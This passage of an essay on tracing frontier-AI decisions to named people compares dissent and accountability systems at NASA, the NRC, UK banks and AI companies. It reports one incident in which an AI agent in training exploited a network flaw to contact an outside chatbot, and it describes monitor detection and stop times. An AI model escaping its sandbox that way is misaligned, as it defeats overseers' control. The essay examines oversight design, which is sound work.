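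The dissenters still got the result they wanted, at least on the return flight. NASA brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts came home on another company's spacecraft. During the descent a different thruster failed, leaving a single backup whose loss would have killed anyone on board. The case is therefore a reason to criticize the atmosphere in which NASA made the decision, but not the decision itself. People also shouted their objections in meetings, so we can't tell from this case how much the formal process contributed.

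Assigning responsibility went less well. Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator after the flight, promised "leadership accountability" and said the failures had reached his predecessor's level. When reporters asked what this would mean in practice, he gave few specifics. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) took him to be promising personnel changes. A safety panel had also found that NASA's failure to declare a mishap during the flight left people confused about who had authority over the crew's return. Such confusion makes a procedure for appealing to the next level much less useful, because people can't tell whom to appeal to.

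### Nuclear regulation: objecting before and after a decision

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has one dissent procedure for use before it decides something and another for afterwards.

Several employees usually have to concur in an NRC document before a manager signs it. Under the non-concurrence process, an employee who disagrees can refuse and give her reasons on a form. The managers responsible for the document must respond on the same form, which becomes part of the agency's records. They can then issue the document over her objection. If Thiokol had used such a form, NASA would have received McDonald's reasons for refusing to sign, instead of just a document without his name.

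An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can challenge a position the agency has adopted by filing a differing professional opinion. A small panel reviews the challenge, and the employee can propose candidates for one of its seats. A senior manager then decides and gives written reasons. The employee can appeal the decision to the head of the agency's staff and can ask the NRC to publish the case.

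Staff file only a handful of these opinions in a typical year, and the best-known ones show how hard it is to win. In 2013 Michael Peck, the NRC's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that new evidence about nearby earthquake faults meant the reactors no longer met the terms of their licence and should be shut down until the owner could show that they did. The panel disagreed, he lost his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running. Joram Hopenfeld had more success, but it took about ten years. He raised concerns about cracked steam-generator tubes in the early 1990s, and in 2001 the agency's independent advisers agreed that several of his points needed more work. That may be a normal time for settling a technical dispute, but it is far too long for someone who thinks a plant is unsafe today.

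Some staff have bypassed both procedures. In 2016 seven NRC engineers petitioned their own agency as private citizens over a flaw in the electrical systems of nearly every American reactor. They presumably thought a public petition would achieve more than another internal filing.

The results of these procedures are fairly typical of American agencies. *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of official dissent channels by the watchdog group POGO, distinguishes channels that only report a disagreement to leaders from those that investigate and resolve it. The second kind exists mostly where the disputes are technical. The comparison found few public cases in which using a channel had led to a change or even to serious reconsideration. Some successes must go unnoticed, as they do at AI companies, but an agency that wanted its staff to trust the procedure would have good reason to publicise them.

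The NRC bans retaliation against people who use either procedure. But a study of reprisal that its enforcement office completed in 2018 described some staff who believed that raising a differing view had harmed their careers, and others who kept quiet because they feared it would. Although these beliefs are weak evidence of how often managers retaliate, they are much better evidence of whether people will speak up.

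### The UK Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to hold any senior banker responsible. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported that top bankers had escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". This is Thompson's problem of many hands, and Parliament responded by making banks divide up responsibility before anything goes wrong.

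The Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016 and now covers most of the financial industry. It has three main parts:

- Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what she is in charge of. The regulators must approve her before she takes the job.
- Each bank keeps a responsibilities map, a single document showing how these statements fit together and who reports to whom, so that gaps and overlaps are visible.
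- If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can penalise her if she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop it.

Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament dropped this requirement in 2016, before it took effect, so regulators must now prove that a manager failed to take them. The test is close to the one the German court applied in the leather-spray case, so a manager's objection to a risky project would count as one step but might not be enough.

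Two cases show how the regime has been applied. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, learned of an anonymous letter that criticised a recently hired senior employee and Staley's own part in the matter. He had the bank's security team try to identify the author, but they failed. In 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the two main regulators, fined him £642,430 for acting without due skill, care and diligence. They said he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance. They did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job.

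Bank staff learned from the fine that even a chief executive may not try to identify a whistleblower. The regulators also require larger banks to appoint a director as "whistleblowers' champion" to oversee how the bank treats people who report concerns. But the regime's maps and statements contributed little to this case, because Staley had given the order himself and an investigator would have identified him without them.

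They mattered more at TSB, a bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. A sister company had built and run the new system for TSB, and Abarca was the senior manager responsible for that arrangement. The regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB kept checking whether the supplier could do the work, or got enough assurance that it was ready.

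Without a named owner, each side could have blamed the other, much as Nissenbaum described for software built by several companies. Abarca answered for a specific failure of supervision, not for the whole disaster, which fits Thompson's recommendation to ask narrower questions. However, the person whose responsibilities are mapped most clearly may not always be the most blameworthy. The board had approved the migration too, and the regulators fined no other individual for it. The bank's fine was nearly 600 times as large as his.

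Regulators fined only a handful of senior managers in the regime's first ten years. This might mean that managers are behaving better because they know they could be fined, or that cases are hard to prove. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95 per cent of surveyed firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms have a motive to tell their regulator that its rules work, so this is weaker evidence than it appears. A better test would be whether banks with clearer responsibility maps break fewer rules.

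In July 2025 the Treasury and both regulators proposed reforms meant to halve the regime's burden on firms, partly by requiring advance approval for fewer roles and letting firms report changes to responsibilities less often. Fewer approvals need not make responsibility harder to trace, but out-of-date records of who is responsible could. An investigator needs to know who was in charge on the day of the decision, and managers change jobs most often when a project is in trouble.

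### What a dissenter gets from each system

| | Protection | Written answer | Delay | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Formal Dissent | Ban on retribution | An explanation from whoever rejects the dissent | Not automatic | No |
| NRC non-concurrence | Ban on retaliation | Yes, before the agency issues the document | Usually a short one, while managers reply | No |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Ban on retaliation | Yes, with an appeal | No, as the decision already stands | No |
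| UK Senior Managers Regime | Whistleblowing rules, and possible fines for managers who break them | No general right to one | No | No |

The best-supported feature of a dissent process is a route that takes the objection itself, not a manager's summary, to the person who decides. In the Challenger case, the people at the top didn't know about the dispute, and both they and the investigators thought that knowing would probably have changed the decision. Good evidence also supports settling in advance who has to prove what, since engineers on two spacecraft nearly four decades apart said the burden of proof had shifted onto them.

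There is less evidence for written answers. They give outsiders something to check, as the published Diablo Canyon case did, but it is hard to find decisions that they changed. Naming a responsible manager in advance demonstrably helps a regulator find someone to question, but the evidence on whether it makes the manager more careful comes mostly from firms' own accounts. Bans on retaliation look weakest on their own, because staff don't trust them. McDonald got his position back because Congress threatened his employer's income.

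None of the four procedures gives an ordinary dissenter a veto, though another spaceflight procedure comes close. Before a launch, the controllers ask each station in turn whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this as a model of what it means to be able to say no. But Thiokol had something very like a veto in 1986, since Hardy had said that he would not launch against its advice. The veto belonged to four managers rather than to the engineers who wanted to use it, and the managers gave it up in half an hour. They had a customer to keep. Thiokol's $800 million contract with NASA was due for renewal that year, and the company faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch.

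## What would make a frontier AI decision traceable to people?

The fax that cleared Challenger for launch carried one manager's name and gave no sign that his engineers disagreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to keep a much fuller record of important decisions, and want someone to have the power to stop those decisions.

### A record made before the decision

The company would complete most of the record before it acted. The record would state:

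- whose evidence the company relied on
- which people objected in advance, and on what grounds
- which person made the decision
- whether the company could still halt or undo it
- how things turned out.

The decision owner has to be a person with real authority, not a committee or a job title. The record shows whether the company accepted, overrode or ignored each challenge, and it names anyone who overrode a warning. If things went badly, reviewers would look for a written reason for the override. The challenge should come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going ahead. Ben, the safety executive who voted no and then ran the launch, might not qualify as a challenger if he earned a bonus for launching on time.

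An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would learn from a summary that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The summary would omit challengers' names so that junior staff could object without suffering for it. This would keep journalists from identifying Dev, the evaluator who wrote the warning, but his managers already know what he wrote. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore also want challengers to have the protection that Toyota gives its assembly workers, any of whom can stop the line without punishment.

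They ask each company to show that someone has used its stop authority or tested it under independent observation, or to admit that neither has happened. They don't treat the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops can mean either careful checking or poor work earlier on. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative. That figure would help expose the kind of tame dissent that Thomson saw in the White House. If a company had logged forty challenges and changed no decisions, its staff could reasonably doubt that anyone was listening.

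The proposal has three stages. First, without needing anyone else's agreement, a company could publish its records and a list of who holds which powers. Second, a contract would let an outside supervisor halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. Third, legislation would bind companies that refused to sign the contract.

Rosenbacke and colleagues call this a start. They support it with theories of accountability and a list of fifty older institutions, from juries to flight recorders, but say that "none of these theories establishes that the proposed measures will work". The list is also weak evidence, because they chose the examples to illustrate their idea. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

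Requiring a single owner fits badly with a committee that decides by vote. If the chair signs for the result, she may be signing for a release she voted against. If the committee only advises and the chief executive decides, the chief executive owns the decision, but the five members who supported the release answer only for their advice. When the committee itself decides, a list of all seven members with their votes and reasons would be more accurate than one signature.

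### What Europe requires

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already commit to allocating responsibility for the gravest risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and signing can help a company show that it complies with the AI Act. The Code divides the responsibility into four tasks: overseeing how the company handles those risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and checking that the arrangements work. A company can meet the commitment partly by giving the monitoring task to an executive who isn't also in charge of research or product development. Ben would be a poor choice for that task because he also ran the launch.

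The Code assigns responsibility by type of risk rather than by decision. A company could put an executive in charge of cyber risk and still have no record of who approved a release despite a warning about hospitals. The Code also encourages a culture in which staff can challenge decisions, but this falls well short of requiring a written answer to each challenge.

An outsider may learn little from a company's commitment to allocate responsibility. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, written partly for the AI Act, names companies and a board but no individual. OpenAI says the framework covers models it has released, but covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. A decision to let staff use a dangerous model might therefore fall partly outside the framework.

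Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on these models, and it can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These consequences follow from breaking the law, but overruling a dissenter is not illegal.

### OpenAI's reviews and outside assessors

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November document, the review covers both the model and its safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage. OpenAI also wants safety documentation before a training run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north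 star" and is still writing the rules.

The division of power may also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework that lets its leaders reject the advisory group's recommendations.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August. In a smaller incident on 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞. It then paused again, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that halts a model's output within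 35 seconds of an order. This is a great improvement if the equipment caused the delay in September, but it won't help much if people spent most of those hours deciding what to do.

OpenAI can therefore give three of the four things that Rosenbacke and colleagues require in an answer: a date, a measurable number and a stop that someone has used. The fourth, the name of the person who gave the order, is missing.

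Any OpenAI employee can nominate an incident for publication. If people disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Staff can use this process to get facts out, but only about incidents, such as a model breaking through a safeguard. Dev complains that managers rewrote a sentence, and it isn't clear that this would count as an incident.

Outsiders have also begun to examine AI companies from the inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced pilots with four research organisations and set out rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because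 a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

Suppose Dev's company had assessors on the same terms, and he told them that managers had softened his warning. If the company refused to confirm this, the assessors could report the refusal but not what Dev had said. They could publish his claim only if they found the earlier drafts themselves, so it would matter a great deal whether they could search the company's documents.

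OpenAI's assessors may struggle to hear from someone like Dev. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

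Relying on a few approved employees is also risky because the company can dismiss them. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety staff, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the firings show the danger of trusting companies to supervise themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he isn't a neutral observer. But whatever OpenAI's reasons, outside investigators who lose their main contact will find it harder to learn what happened.

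### Anthropic and the White House accord

Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025, its rules for handling increasingly capable models, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead with a model. They had to send their decision, along with feedback from staff, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint most of the directors. Staff could also report breaches of the policy anonymously. The February 2026 version relies more on published risk reports and no longer commits Anthropic to pausing unilaterally if its safeguards fall short. The company can still choose to pause, but an objector can no longer cite a rule that requires it to.

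Anthropic has also promised outside evaluators a permanent place in the company, with an employee's access. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but consider it weaker than bank supervision, which Anthropic itself gives as a model. A bank can't cut off its supervisor's pay, both sides know the steps that lead from a question to an order, and the supervisor can forbid certain actions. The evaluators have a right to publish, but they lack all three of these safeguards. Publication can still put strong pressure on a company, especially one that depends on its reputation for caution, but it may come after the training run or release that worried the evaluator.

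The most recent US commitments come from the White House accord of September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since accepted. By 31 December each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

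Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said company boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). These reviews could give directors like Ana, who voted against the release, a source of information that managers don't control. But that depends on what the auditor examines. If the company's standards don't require evaluators' original words to reach the committee, an auditor could find that the company followed every rule in the hospital case.

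| | Who decides | Who can stop it | Where the company records dissent | Who outside sees it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal | A named owner | A named person inside, and later an outside supervisor | In the decision record, beforehand | The supervisor in full, the public in summary | A name on the record, and a review if things go badly |
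| EU Code of Practice | People the company chooses | The company; the Commission can ask it to withdraw a model | No set place for each objection | The EU's AI Office, through reports and requests | Nothing unless the company breaks the law |
| OpenAI | Its leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Its leaders; the board committee can delay a release | No set place announced | Assessors, within agreed limits | No stated penalty |
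| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, or the board | Staff feedback, and an anonymous channel for breaches | Evaluators, once in place | No stated penalty |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | Left to the company | The auditor it hires | No legal penalty |

None of the existing arrangements publicly commits a company to answering a dissenter in writing before it goes ahead with a decision. This commitment would be easy to add, since a company could make it without a new law and without disclosing how the model works.

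### The hospital release under two kinds of record

Suppose the release committee's minutes record only that it approved the release. After the attacks, an investigator compares the minutes with what a full record would have contained.

| | From the minutes alone | From a full record |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | She belonged to the committee | She voted no, what she asked, and what answer she got |
| Ben | He belonged to the committee and ran the launch | He voted no, gave reasons, and then agreed to run the launch |
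| Chloe, the researcher who trained the model | Nothing | When she objected, who read her objection and what they replied |
| Dev | Nothing | His original warning, each change to it, and who made it |

A reader who has only the minutes can't tell Ana and Ben from the five who voted yes. Ana may be even worse off, since the law in many American states presumes that a director agreed unless she put her dissent on record. Chloe and Dev don't appear in the minutes at all, so they would have to come forward with their own copies of what they wrote, if the company let them keep any.

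The full record would help Ana most. It would show whether she had pressed for the evidence or only voted, which the German court in the leather-spray case would have wanted to know. It would look worse for Ben, because the entry after his objection would show him taking charge of the launch. He would welcome it only if it also showed he had asked for something in return, such as a smaller first release.

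Chloe's position depends on how far back the record goes. A record of the release decision can include her objection but can't show what she knew when she trained the model. For that, the company would need a similar record of the decision to start training. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to cover such earlier decisions.

Whether the record names Dev depends on how the company fills in the first entry. If it credits the evidence to whoever wrote the committee's summary, the record will list the launch manager and omit Dev again. To avoid this, the company would have to attach the evaluator's own signed text.

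That requirement alone might have prevented the attacks. Suppose, as before, that Dev put the chance of a successful attack at 70 per cent and that the committee would have refused any release above 50. If the members had seen his report, they would have refused. If the department head still thought he had overlooked the hospitals' newer software, she would have had to say so in a written reply to him instead of quietly lowering his figure. Dev could then have tested the newer software or explained why it made no difference.

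If the company released the model anyway, the investigator would know who had overridden Dev and why. To decide how much blame each person deserved, she would still have to judge whether the reason was good, what the owner could have checked in the time available, and whether Chloe's objection was strong enough to justify continuing to work there.

### Scapegoats and self-protection

A company could name a mid-level manager as the decision owner for a release that the chief executive had in effect already approved. The manager would then take the blame for a decision she had no real power to refuse. Even an honest record could lead investigators to stop at the most visible name, as may have happened at TSB, where regulators fined only one individual.

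Listing everyone who supplied evidence, challenged the decision or overrode a warning makes it harder to scapegoat the decision's owner, because the owner is then one of several people named. An investigator can also ask whether anyone in the owner's post has ever refused a release, and what happened to that person. If nobody has refused, or the last person to refuse lost her job, the owner is probably a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a complex failure won't always trace to one decision or one person. In the hospital case, the failure traces to at least three edits, five votes and a launch.

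Naming people also gives them a reason to protect themselves. Staff may object to everything, which makes serious warnings harder to notice. Owners may refuse releases that are worth making, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients.

Suppose the owner of a launch decision gains 1 unit, in pay and credit, if the launch goes ahead, but loses 100 if a disaster is traced to her. She does better by refusing whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent. If everyone else gains 5 units from the launch and loses 100 in a disaster, she should refuse only above 5 per cent, so she will block some good releases. But if nobody can trace the decision to her, and she loses only 10 units in a disaster, she will approve releases with up to a 10 per cent chance of disaster, twice what she should. These invented numbers illustrate how making decisions traceable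 can replace recklessness with excessive caution.

A review that judges how people decided, instead of how things turned out, would reduce the owner's fear. She would be safe if she had read the evidence, answered the warning and given a sensible reason. A company could also record which models it held back and what was lost by delaying them, so that people would have to justify caution too. Objectors could also be required to state what evidence or safeguard would satisfy them. Ana could do this easily, while someone who objected only to have an objection on file would find it harder.

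None of this will fully reassure an owner after a disaster, because reviewers tend to judge a decision more harshly when they know people died. A company about to release a model capable of mass harm should probably accept some excess caution. It has less reason to accept it for a minor update, which is a good argument for requiring the full record only for important decisions.

### Courts and secrecy

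Lawyers may object that courts can demand these records. An evaluator who expects a hostile lawyer to read her words may write less plainly or make her point by phone, and the record would then contain only what she thought was safe to write.

But courts can already demand emails, drafts and chat messages, and a company without a proper record may have to explain a few alarming messages without their context. A careful reply to Dev would be useful evidence in the company's defence if the reply was sound. Some of the lawyers' worry is really that people will discover bad decisions, which the record is meant to help them do.

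The rest of the worry is reasonable. American patient safety law has a partial solution that could be copied for AI companies. Under a 2005 law, hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to approved safety organisations, and courts generally can't use those analyses in malpractice suits. The protection doesn't cover the patient's original medical records. A similar law could protect frank discussion after an AI incident while leaving the record of the decision open to the courts. Families such as the Raines, who sued OpenAI without knowing who had approved the release, would need that record. Dev would still have to write his warning knowing that a court might read it, though he presumably wanted it to be read.

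A harder objection is that secrecy could leave the public knowing who made a decision but without the evidence to judge whether anger at that person is fair. A company can't publish Dev's full report, because it explains how to attack a hospital. The company might also call something confidential because it is embarrassing.

Rosenbacke and colleagues rely on the supervisor to solve this. The company would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it withheld, and the supervisor would see the evidence itself. But no such supervisor exists yet. Until one does, the public would depend on assessors and auditors chosen by the companies, so the objection largely succeeds.

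In the meantime, a company could still publish a digital fingerprint of the record on the day of the decision. This is a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered a word, and it reveals nothing about the contents. A court or regulator that obtained the record years later could use the code to confirm that nobody had added or removed a dissent after the attacks. The fingerprint can't prove that the record was truthful to begin with.

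### Giving people power as well as a record

Even a complete record would, by itself, leave Dev with the knowledge and the committee with the power. Some of the designs would change what people know or can do, so that someone could be held responsible.

| Design | Effect on responsibility |
|---|---|
| Recorded votes and reasons | Reveals who supported the release and why |
| Auditors or assessors who publish | Reveals some of what the company knew |
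| Evaluators' original words go to the committee | Gives the members knowledge, so that they can't plead ignorance |
| A written answer before going ahead | Gives the decision owner a duty to deal with the warning |
| A temporary hold for evaluators | Gives Dev some power, and responsibility for using it |
| An outside supervisor with a stop | Gives someone beyond the company power, and responsibility for using it |

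Power without a record is risky too, because nobody could tell whether it had been used well. But a record can't make up for a lack of power. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes an example at Axon, which makes Tasers. In 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board of outside advisers. Nine of the eleven members resigned. Everyone could see who had objected, but the advisers had almost no power except to resign.

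Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may check less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to assess risks. The same could happen once everyone knows that Dev can halt a release. Giving too many people a veto could also make it nearly impossible to release anything. If five evaluators could each block a release, and each independently blocked one safe model in ten by mistake, at least one of them would block a safe model 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

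A short hold would be easier to accept than a veto. Dev might be able to suspend a release for three days, during which the decision owner would have to read Dev's original warning and answer it in writing. A mistaken hold would delay the release by three days, while a justified one would give Ana and Ben time to read the same warning and persuade two colleagues.

Dev can now say that he had no vote, but with this power he would lose that excuse. If he could have suspended the release but let it go ahead to avoid annoying his manager, he would share the blame for it as a negative enactor. Some evaluators might prefer to stay advisers for that reason. An outside supervisor would be in the same position. Switzerland's financial regulator had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it never used the strongest of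 those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The company must also not be able to remove the hold quietly. At Thiokol, managers used the company's veto on the engineers' behalf, then withdrew it after a private discussion. Dev's hold should therefore last its full three days unless he withdraws it or someone above him overrides it and signs a statement of the reason.
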